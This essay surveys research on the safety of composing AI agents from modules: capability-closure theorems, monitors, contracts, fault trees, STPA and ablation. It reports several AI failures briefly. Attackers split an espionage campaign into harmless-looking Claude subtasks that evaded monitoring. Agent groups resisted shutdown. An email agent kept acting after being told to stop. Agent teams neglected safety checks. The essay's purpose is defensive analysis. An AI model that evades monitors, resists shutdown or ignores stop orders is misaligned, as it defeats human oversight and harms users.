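The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents built around a language model are easier to understand and direct than earlier AI agents. Such an agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences. A program passes these sentences to the model, which writes a plan, and the program carries out the plan. Anyone can read the files to find out what the agent is trying to do.

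Giving such an agent the right goal should also be easier. In an earlier experiment, researchers wanted an AI system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead. A developer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model does not interpret that as an instruction to flip the brick.

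Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from an earlier estimate that, if someone built artificial general intelligence, there would be about a 10% chance of people losing control of it with catastrophic results. They calculated that language agents could reduce this chance to 1.9% or even 0.05%. Both figures rest on reductions that they chose to illustrate the argument, not measured ones.

The weak point is the language model, which might have goals that don't appear in its written plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that nobody tells the model its answers are driving an agent, and that it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. A commenter objected that developers would train models specifically to act as agents. Kirk-Giannini answered that this would be a different kind of system from the one he and Goldstein had described.

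As the commenter predicted, leading laboratories now train models to work as subagents under a coordinator, according to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026). A model trained this way may well know that it is running an agent. A checker can still examine readable plans, but they are weaker evidence about the model's aims than was assumed in calculating the 1.9% figure.

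*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for modularity that depends less on the model's goals. Some harms require several abilities at once. To leak a secret on a stranger's instructions, for example, an agent must be able to read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages to the outside world, a combination known as the lethal trifecta.

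Hyland and colleagues propose giving these abilities to separate agents with limited information and permissions. One agent summarises private data, another reads untrusted web pages in a sandbox, and a third sends only content that a verifier has approved. An attack then has to cross an interface, where software can log, filter or block it. On this view, a powerful planner may be acceptable if it has no authority to act, and even a weak executor may be dangerous if it has too many permissions.

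They do not claim that this guarantees safety. Even if each of n parts satisfies its own requirement P, the whole may lack the desired safety property G:

P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> and … and P<sub>n</sub> ⇏ G

The crossed arrow means "does not imply". Hyland and colleagues regard modularity as "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee" until someone proves when the implication holds. They also warn that agents could reassemble a dangerous combination by delegating work to one another.

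### Spera's theorem

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. In Spera's model, a capability is anything a system can do, such as searching for flights. A rule has two sets of capabilities, inputs S and outputs T. It fires only when every capability in S is present, and then adds every capability in T.

The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is A plus everything the rules can eventually produce from it. To calculate it, one applies every rule whose inputs are all present, adds the outputs to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears.

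Spera illustrates this with an agent that books a trip to Paris. The agent starts with two capabilities, interpreting the request and looking up the traveller's profile. Interpreting the request lets it search for flights, search for hotels and check visa requirements. The two searches and the profile together then let it find the best price, but any two of them would not be enough. After five rounds, the closure contains all twelve capabilities in the example, including a discounted package of flight, hotel and insurance.

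A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The theorem is that two sets can each be safe even though their union is not. The proof uses only three capabilities and one rule. Let u<sub>1</sub> be reading confidential files, u<sub>2</sub> sending messages to outsiders, and f the forbidden capability of leaking confidential files. The rule is {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>} → {f}.

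1. An agent with only u<sub>1</sub> is safe. The rule also needs u<sub>2</sub>, so it never fires, and cl({u<sub>1</sub>}) = {u<sub>1</sub>}.
2. An agent with only u<sub>2</sub> is safe for the same reason, and cl({u<sub>2</sub>}) = {u<sub>2</sub>}.
3. If the agents pool their capabilities, both inputs are present and the rule fires. Then cl({u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>}) = {u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>, f}, which contains the forbidden capability.

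Two safe agents could not form an unsafe pair if every rule had a single input. Any unsafe result the pair could reach would then trace back through a chain of rules to one starting capability. The agent that held that capability could have reached that result alone, so it would not have been safe.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Spera's contribution is applying it to AI agents. Logicians already knew that if-then rules of this form behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. In a follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, an established language for database queries.

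The model also assumes that a capability, once gained, is never lost, but a real permission may expire when a task ends. A related limitation, which matters more for agents with checkers, is that removing something from a safe system can never make it unsafe in this model. But if a developer removes a checker that blocks deletion, the email assistant can delete mail. To represent this, an analyst has to list "deletion requests go through unchecked" as a capability, and would probably do so only after thinking of that failure.

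### How often safe parts combine badly

Rules with several inputs seem to be common. Spera found at least one such joint dependency in 42.6% of 900 public records of tasks that use several tools. The rate was 47.4% for ToolBench records and 36.5% for TaskBench records. Software identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and Spera had not yet completed a planned check on two other datasets with independent labels.

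Most joint dependencies are presumably harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. So the 42.6% figure means that rules like the one in the theorem are common, but it doesn't mean that safe parts often cause harm together.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked directly for harm in an agent that learns from experience by updating its memory, its prompts and skills, and its tools. In one of their examples, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may see bank accounts, and another stores the details of a new account. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

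For each pair of updates to different components, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They kept a pair only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and if each update left it able to do its task. They then tested sets of three updates, keeping only those in which every smaller combination had passed.

| Benchmark | Pairs kept | Unsafe pairs | Triples kept | Unsafe triples |
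|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

No attacker designed these updates. The rates vary so much with the choice of tasks that none of them is a good estimate for ordinary use. The agent also ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B. The 18 unsafe triples are the most worrying result, because a developer who had tested every update alone and in pairs would have found nothing wrong.

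Attackers can also create dangerous combinations deliberately. Anderson describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude split the work into tasks that looked harmless, then gave those tasks to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the operation. Anderson adds that the reports that laboratories publish with new models contain almost no tests of how groups of agents behave.

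Willingness to accept shutdown may not carry over from single agents to groups either. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that when agents take one another's choices into account, they can resist shutdown as a group even if each one alone would let a person switch it off.

### Finding the smallest dangerous combinations

Spera's theorem shows that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, and it also shows what to check for. A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that can produce something forbidden, but becomes safe if any one of them is removed. Spera proves that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. The lethal trifecta is an example with three capabilities.

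In effect, Hyland and colleagues propose never giving any single agent a complete set of this kind. The theorem does not refute their proposal, because Spera assumes that agents that work together pool everything they can do, and a good interface prevents that. Suppose the agent that reads private files can pass only "yes" or "no" to the agent that sends emails. The emailing agent cannot send a file it has never received. If the interface let the file's contents through, the theorem would apply again. With separate agents, safety therefore depends on the interfaces, and a developer needs evidence that they work.

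Checking one combination is quick if the rules are known, because the time needed to calculate a closure grows roughly in proportion to the length of the rule list. Confirming that five capabilities form a minimal unsafe set takes six closure calculations, one for the whole set and one with each capability removed. Because this method is fast, Spera appears to be mistaken in classifying the problem as coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast method probably does not exist.

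Finding every minimal unsafe set can take much longer. Suppose a forbidden result needs ten ingredients, and each ingredient has its own two tools, either of which can supply it. The twenty tools then form 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets, and each additional ingredient doubles the number.

Nobody has a complete list of rules for a language model, so a developer has to look for dangerous combinations by running the agent. If memory, prompts and tools each have ten entries, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples of entries from different components. Adding one memory creates another 120 combinations to test.

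Zhang and colleagues reduced this work with a monitor that keeps a list of suspect combinations. Some have occurred before, and a language model flags others as plausible. The monitor checks an action only when every item in a listed combination is present. It added 20 to 33 seconds to each task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. Of the 43 unsafe pairs, 3 still caused harm with the monitor and 1 when every action was checked. The monitor cannot catch a combination missing from its list, and the tests did not include attackers who might look for one.

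*Unsafe Only in Combination* describes a similar defence, which alters tool calls that would complete a dangerous combination. Across three benchmarks, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.0% to 1.2%.

Another approach restricts what can combine, so nobody has to list the combinations. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can pass every permission check on its individual tools and still read a confidential document, summarise it and send the summary to an outsider. Their software attaches permissions to data and combines them much as FIDES combines its labels, so a ban on sending the document outside the company also covers the summary. This works only for movements of data that the software can detect.

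### Contracts between modules

Engineers also reason from parts to wholes with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract for a module consists of an assumption A about what the module will receive and a guarantee G about what it will then do. A module M satisfies the contract if

behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

A module satisfies its contract if it meets the guarantee whenever the assumption is true. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and guarantees that the agent stays within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can pay out too much without breaking its contract.

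Contracts can establish something about the whole agent only if each module's assumptions follow from what other modules guarantee or from known facts about the agent's surroundings. Suppose the contract for the email assistant's checker assumes that the shared log contains only genuine permissions, and guarantees that the checker approves a deletion only if the log records permission. The planner's contract guarantees only that it requests one of the four acts. If the planner writes a false permission in the log, both modules can satisfy their contracts while the assistant deletes the message without permission, because neither contract guarantees that the log is accurate.

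Assumptions are especially hard to state for language models. An expenses tool can require a date in a fixed format and reject anything else. A planner that reads email might need to assume that a message contains no attempt to manipulate it, but nobody can turn that into an exact test. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also describes translating informal wishes and policies into checkable conditions as an open problem.

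Bensalem and colleagues use probabilities because nobody can guarantee a language model's behaviour with certainty. In their example, a care robot plans to visit three rooms. One layer compares the plan with the caregiver's instructions and the rules, another checks whether conditions in the building allow it, and a third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee is an assumption that the next layer relies on.

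If each layer works 99% of the time when the previous one has worked, all three work about 97% of the time. At that rate, the chance of completing 100 independent tasks without a failure is about 5%.

Programs often rely on the model itself to uphold its guarantees. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model and act on its reply. Without seeing the code, one AI agent worked out what each place should require. Another extracted what the code actually required, and human reviewers checked both agents' work.

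At 82% of these places, the program had checks both before and after the call. Yet 63% of the expected conditions were unmet, and only 5.3% of the places met all of theirs. Nothing enforced 67% of the conditions that programs set in the prompt. The agent Codewhale, for example, checks whether a reply contains code but not whether anyone has approved running it. It then runs the code outside any sandbox, although its documentation says the feature is sandboxed.

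The 63% depends on how demanding the AI agent's expectations were, so the practical tests are stronger evidence that the gaps matter. Weng and colleagues tested 60 ways a missing condition might lead to harm, and 38 worked. Enforcing the condition in code stopped all 38.

A contract may leave out something important even if every module satisfies it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment that is within budget according to the agent's records, although the service may have charged extra fees.

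### Safety checks that nobody owns

A system can also be unsafe because dividing the work left nobody to check the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. The manager divided each task into eight parts and gave one to each programmer, so each agent acted as a module of a larger system. The researchers tested five Claude models, using the same model for every agent in a team, with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

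In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of those patients, which would bring the average to at least $1,445, so no program could meet both goals. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught.

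With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team scored 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 or less with the other two models. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. The gap on that task was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

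Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it.

The sepsis gap averaged 24 points across the five models. It shrank to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. They accounted for only 16% of the gap on the news task, a share that was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements but only observed the behaviours, so the 84% may not be entirely causal.

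They also tried several remedies. A safety lead is a programmer who is responsible for the finished system's safety and may change any file. The manager writes a safety document, which sets out requirements for the whole system, before dividing the work. The table shows each remedy's average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
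| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy, although it did not fully close the gap on the news task. The two seem to work differently. The lead made testing and repair more likely, while the document hardly changed either but probably made the programmers more cautious in their own parts. All these results come from Claude models on tasks that forced a choice between safety and another goal.

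Spera's model would miss this kind of failure because the team lost a check that the single agent had often carried out without being told, rather than gaining a dangerous capability. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised analysing components one by one for a related reason, that accidents can happen when every component works as specified.

Adding more checks on the separate parts did not reliably help. Having reviewers approve each programmer's work did not close the sepsis gap, even when the reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for the system's safety, or telling them to report concerns to the manager.

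## What does component analysis in engineering show?

Engineers who design reactors and aircraft have long had to judge a whole system from what they know about its parts. Their methods can show a developer which part of an agent to improve first and which to protect most carefully, and these may be different parts. But engineers devised these methods for hardware such as pumps and valves, and language models differ from such hardware in ways that affect the results.

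### Failure modes and fault trees

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part of a system could fail, then works out what could cause each failure, how it would affect the system and how anyone would notice it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace the use of FMEA and fault trees to military technology in the 1940s and later the Apollo programme.

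Many analysts also score each failure for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A failure that scores 2, 9 and 3 gets 54. If the analyst raises only the last score to 4, the product jumps to 72. Ariyo, Eckert and Clarkson (2007) note in *Prioritising Engineering Change Propagation Risk Estimates* that such jumps can make comparisons between two products misleading.

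*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI. Its list of failures includes poor training data, hallucination, tool timeouts and people trusting the system too readily, and it adds planning and action failures for agents. For the email assistant, one entry would be that the planner requests to delete a message the user needs. The cause might be a misreading or an attack, and the existing safeguard is the checker. Since each entry describes one failure, an FMEA can easily miss harm that requires two failures together.

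Fault tree analysis, which *JFTA-Bench* (2026) describes as "top-down, deductive", starts from an unwanted event. The analyst writes that event at the top, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. Real trees can be large, and the 126 in *JFTA-Bench* average 140 nodes.

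Suppose the top event is that the email assistant deletes a message the user needs. This happens if A and B both occur, or if C occurs:

- A: the planner wrongly requests deletion.
- B: the checker would wrongly approve a request to delete the message.
- C: the executor deletes a message it should keep.

A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together cause the top event, but would not if any one were removed. This tree has two, {A, B} and {C}. An analyst can find them without knowing any probabilities. They resemble Spera's minimal unsafe sets, but consist of failures instead of capabilities.

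### Three measures of importance

Now suppose that A and B each have a probability of 0.1 per message, C has a probability of 0.001, and the three are independent. The probability of losing a message is then

Q = 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)(1 − 0.001) = 0.01099

Out of 100,000 messages the user needs, the assistant would delete about 1,099. The planner and checker would fail together on about 1,000 of these and the executor would fail on about 100, with one message in both groups.

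Rausand, in *Component Importance*, sets out several ways to measure how much each part matters, including these three:

- Fussell–Vesely importance is the probability that a cut set containing the part has failed, given that the system has failed. It measures the part's share of the present risk.
- Risk achievement worth is the risk if the part were certain to fail, divided by the present risk.
- Birnbaum importance is the risk if the part were certain to fail, minus the risk if it were certain to work.

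| Failure | Fussell–Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (planner) | 0.91 | 9.2 | 0.10 |
| B (checker) | 0.91 | 9.2 | 0.10 |
| C (executor) | 0.09 | 91 | 0.99 |

The planner's share is 0.01 / 0.01099, or about 91%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the planner and the checker contribute to the same accidents. If the planner were certain to fail, the assistant would lose a message whenever the checker or the executor failed. The probability of losing a message would then be 0.1009, about nine times the present risk. If the executor were certain to fail, the assistant would lose every message, about 91 times the present risk.

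The executor therefore ranks last by its share of present risk and first by what would happen if it failed. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) similarly distinguished between a reactor feature's importance for reducing risk further and its importance for keeping risk at its present level. Halving the planner's failure rate would cut the assistant's risk by 45%, while halving the executor's would cut it by 4.5%. A developer who wants to reduce risk further should improve the planner or the checker, but should set the strictest limits on who can alter the executor.

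Fussell–Vesely importance is close to what a module contributes on average, and risk achievement worth is closer to its worst-case influence. But even risk achievement worth covers only the failure named in the tree. A compromised executor could also forward mail to a stranger, which this tree leaves out.

A part's Birnbaum importance is the probability that the other parts are in a state where this one decides the outcome. For the planner, that means the checker has failed and the executor has not, which gives 0.1 × 0.999. The calculation does not use the part's own failure rate, so it is convenient for a new module whose failure rate is still unknown. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates for every part and collecting better data only for those with high Birnbaum importance, which could save a developer a lot of testing.

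The measures can disagree even about two parts that do the same job. Suppose the assistant has two checkers and deletes a message only if both fail. One fails 1 time in 100 and the other 1 time in 10. The better checker has a Birnbaum importance of 0.1 and the worse one 0.01, because the better one more often has to make up for the other's failure. But making either checker perfect would remove the same amount of risk.

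### Cut-offs and groups of parts

In 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was considering using importance measures to decide which reactor parts need special treatment. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that parts which matter little individually may matter a great deal as a group. For example, an agent might have twenty minor tools that share one login. A developer who relaxed the tests on each tool because it seemed unimportant could overlook what would happen if someone stole the login.

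The committee also considered the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. One scheme rated a part "high" if it had a Fussell–Vesely importance above 0.005 and a risk achievement worth above 2, or if either measure passed a much higher limit. Other schemes used different numbers, and the committee said that nobody knew how these choices related to the risk of a reactor accident. The first scheme would rate all three parts of the email assistant "high", so it would not help a developer choose between them.

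### Where a change will spread

Developers often change a working module and then have to decide what else to retest. Engineers plan for such changes with a design structure matrix, a square table that lists the same parts along the top and the side and shows which parts depend on which. Clarkson, Simons and Eckert (2004) added two estimates for each linked pair of parts: the likelihood that a change to the first will force a change to the second, and the share of the second part's design work that engineers would have to redo.

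A matrix for the version of the email assistant with a shared log might look like this. Each number is the likelihood that changing the module at the top of its column forces a change to the module at the left of its row.

| | Planner | Checker | Executor | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker | 0.3 | – | 0 | 0.4 |
| Executor | 0 | 0.1 | – | 0 |
| Log | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | – |

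A change to the planner can reach the checker directly, with a likelihood of 0.3, or through the log, with a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the two routes are independent, the likelihood that the change reaches the checker is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If the developer would then have to redo a quarter of the checker, the expected rework is 11% of the checker, compared with 7.5% if only the direct route is counted.

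The number of routes grows very quickly. *Heuristics for Change Prediction* (Keller, Eckert and Clarkson, 2006) gives the example of a diesel engine with 41 parts and 254 direct links, which has an expected 8.47 × 10<sup>19</sup> routes. Counting only routes of up to six links leaves about 1.9 million. Keller and colleagues therefore tried three simpler measures: the length of the shortest route between two parts, the number of links that must be cut to separate them, and the number of neighbours they share. Together these explained 58% of the variation in the full method's likelihoods. A developer could use them to decide the order of retests from the agent's graph alone.

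For the engine, the full method's predictions matched past changes and what experienced designers expected. But its inputs are often people's guesses, and Keller and colleagues point out that experts are poor at judging likelihoods. Brahma and Wynn (2023), in *Concepts of change propagation analysis in engineering design*, add that such methods can indicate likely outcomes but cannot predict the effect of a specific change.

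The ranking may not save much work either. Ariyo and colleagues describe a model that divides a helicopter into 19 systems. When engineers considered a change to the weapons system, 12 of the other 18 systems fell into the top three risk categories.

A change to one component can affect another that it isn't directly connected to. Ariyo and colleagues give the example of a car's defroster and alternator. A more powerful defroster can overload the electrical system and force a change to the alternator. In an agent, the limited length of the model's input can create the same kind of dependency. A new tool with a long description leaves less room for the agent's history, so the memory module may start compaction sooner and drop an instruction unrelated to the tool.

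An agent's behaviour can also change when no other module needs redesigning. A new planner may send the checker the same four words as before but request deletion twice as often. For an agent, each number in the matrix should therefore be the likelihood that a module needs retesting. A developer could estimate these likelihoods by testing every module after each of the first few updates and counting how often each module's results changed.

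### Accidents in which no part fails

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however good their parts are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, which Perrow called complex interaction. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to intervene.

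The OpenClaw incident had some of both. By Yue's account, a large inbox led the agent to lose an unrelated instruction, and it kept issuing commands while she told it to stop. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend loose coupling for AI systems because it slows a cascade of failures and gives people time to respond. Loose coupling is related to Simon's near-decomposability, but it concerns time as well as the strength of connections. In the email assistant, holding every deletion for 30 days would loosen the coupling without making any module more accurate.

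There is some evidence that faults in AI agents spread between components. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 385 faults from 40 widely used code repositories and concludes that failures rarely stay within one.

Leveson's objection goes further, because it applies even when nothing breaks. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her first lesson, that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". One of Dobbe's examples is a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the designers had not built the system to recognise a truck crossing its path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Autopilot worked as designed, so a search for a broken part would have missed the problem.

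Reliability isn't necessary either. The email assistant's checker could wrongly block half of all harmless requests and still prevent the planner from having any message deleted, as long as it blocks every deletion.

### STPA for the email assistant

Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems. It treats safety as a control problem, so the analyst asks which commands could put the system in a dangerous state, even if no part has failed. Rismani and colleagues describe the method in four steps.

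**1. The analyst defines the losses and hazards.** For the email assistant, the losses might be that the user misses an important message, or that someone receives a reply the user did not authorise. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, such as an urgent message being somewhere the user will not look. The analyst also draws a boundary around what the developer can control, which includes the mailbox's settings but not the strangers who write to the user.

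The second step is to draw the control structure. The user sets the checker's rules, the checker controls what the executor may do, and the executor changes the mailbox. Information about the results should flow in the opposite direction. In this design, the user receives no notice when the assistant archives a message, and the checker receives no information about what happened to any message.

**The third step is to find the unsafe control actions.** Analysts look for four kinds at every controller, and the table gives an example of each for the checker.

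| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The checker lets through a request to delete a message the user needs |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | The checker replaces a draft reply to an urgent message with "archive" |
| The controller gives a command at the wrong time | The checker approves a deletion before the user has answered a question about it |
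| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The checker lifts a temporary block on deletions before the user has finished sorting the inbox |

**4. The developer works out how each unsafe action could happen.** In the first example, the checker may have false information, perhaps because the shared log wrongly records that the user agreed. The developer could then require that only the user's own action can create a record of permission. In the second, the checker may be working exactly as specified, since "archive" is its fallback and it receives only a one-word request. The developer could require the assistant to notify the user whenever it archives a message in place of another action.

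The archived urgent message is the most useful result, because the earlier fault tree could not have revealed it. No module fails, and the assistant deletes nothing. An analyst could draw another fault tree for missed messages, but would still have to realize that a correct decision by the checker could be a cause. STPA makes this easier to notice because the analyst has to examine every command. It does not estimate how likely each hazard is, so it does not show which one the developer should deal with first.

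### Applications to AI systems

The closest real application is in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the people affected. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email, even though there is no attacker and the calendar and email tools both work.

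Doshi and colleagues' version of STPA starts from what each person values. In their example, an agent reschedules meetings for a user who wants privacy, while a coworker wants prompt notice of changes. The agent must therefore tell everyone affected about each change without revealing private details. The researchers turned these requirements into exact rules about data and the order of tool calls, then tested a formal model of the agent with software that tries every sequence of steps up to a set limit. The software soon found leaks in the model without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The proof covers the model, not a running agent, and it relies on private data being labeled correctly.

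Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues also applied STPA to the organisation around an agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They used it with two related methods to study a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They did not use FMEA or fault trees because both concentrate on failures of individual parts. They found that a valid safeguard can be useless if it acts too late, and that reviewing code changes separately can miss their combined effect. The published frameworks named someone who could expand an agent's use but nobody who could reduce it.

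Carlucci and colleagues warn that companies may have arrangements they do not publish. They also expect different analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards, so one analyst's list of hazards is unlikely to be complete.

A language model could do some of this work, but that adds another system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis.

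Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three systems: one that predicts sepsis in premature infants, one that sets insulin doses and one that generates images for storyboards. The four steps worked for all three but needed adapting, partly because nobody can fully inspect some of the models. People also disagree more about what counts as harm from an image generator than about whether a plane crash is a loss. These studies show that STPA can uncover hazards that a review of separate parts may miss, but they do not measure how many accidents it prevents.

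*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) divides the chance of catastrophe along a failure path without safeguards by the chance with them. This ratio is similar to risk achievement worth, applied to a set of safeguards at once. In a simulated warehouse robot, the safeguards reduced the chance by a factor of about 1.5. The robot's overall risk score was 2,563,283, but Karim and colleagues say their scores are only for comparison and do not correspond to money or physical damage.

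### Failure rates, independence and fixed functions

Probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees and similar models with failure rates to estimate how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. It works best when engineers have records of how often each kind of part fails. A language model has no single failure rate, because its errors depend on what it reads. If the planner's rate were 0.01 instead of 0.1, its share of the risk would fall from 91% to 50%. If an attacker found a message that always fooled the planner, the planner's failure rate on that message would be 1.

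Some results hold despite this uncertainty. The executor's risk achievement worth is about ten times the planner's whatever the planner's failure rate, because changing that rate alters both figures in the same proportion. The ratio still depends on the checker's failure rate, which may be easier to estimate if the checker is a short list of rules. The cut sets can be identified without any failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend estimating likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where there is too little data for exact figures.

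It is also doubtful that the planner and the checker fail independently, since one message may mislead both. If the checker failed whenever the planner did, the risk would be about 0.1, nine times the original estimate.

Finally, an agent's modules can take on new jobs, unlike a valve, which does the same job throughout its life. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They warn that an AI system can fail in ways that its fault tree does not include. For example, if the planner starts writing explanations in the shared log, it gains a new route to the checker that would not appear in a tree drawn before the log existed. The developer would have to redraw the tree as well as update the numbers.

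## What do lesion and gene knockout studies show?

Neuroscientists and geneticists study parts that nobody designed, so unlike most engineers, they start without knowing what each part is for. They often try to find out by disabling a part and seeing what the organism can no longer do. Damage to part of the brain is called a lesion, and a gene that researchers have disabled is called a knockout. Machine-learning researchers call the same method ablation, and use it on parts of language models that nobody designed either.

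According to *Methods matter*, neuroscientists call it a dissociation when a patient with damage to one brain area can no longer do task A but can still do task B. This suggests that the area matters for A in particular, but A may just be the harder task, which almost any damage would affect first. A double dissociation rules this out by adding a lesion elsewhere that impairs B but not A. Saha and colleagues applied this test to small networks.

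Even a double dissociation does not prove that there are two modules. Suppose the email assistant's planner is one language model with a page of instructions. Deleting the sentence about tone spoils its drafts but not its archiving, and deleting the list of newsletters spoils its archiving but not its drafts, even though the same model does both jobs. Separate modules are one good explanation for this pattern, but a researcher has to rule out the others.

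### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions and other neuroscience methods on a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible.

Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 prevented all three games from starting. That leaves at most 385 transistors whose removal prevented some games from starting but not others, including some that affected only one game.

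Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. A transistor will look specific to Donkey Kong if that game needs its function to start and the other two games do not, but a fourth game might need it as well. The 1,565 others may still be useful, since starting three games may use only some of what the processor can do.

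A developer could make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose the email assistant has a tool that converts dates, and the developer tests the assistant with and without the tool on newsletters, complaints and meeting requests. Removing the tool makes only the replies to meeting requests worse, so the developer labels it the meeting module. The label is wrong because the assistant would also need the tool to handle an invoice with a due date, which the tests didn't include.

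Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated a single operation. Isolating one function is very hard in a brain, but a developer can often do it in an agent by writing a test that needs only one function, such as date conversion.

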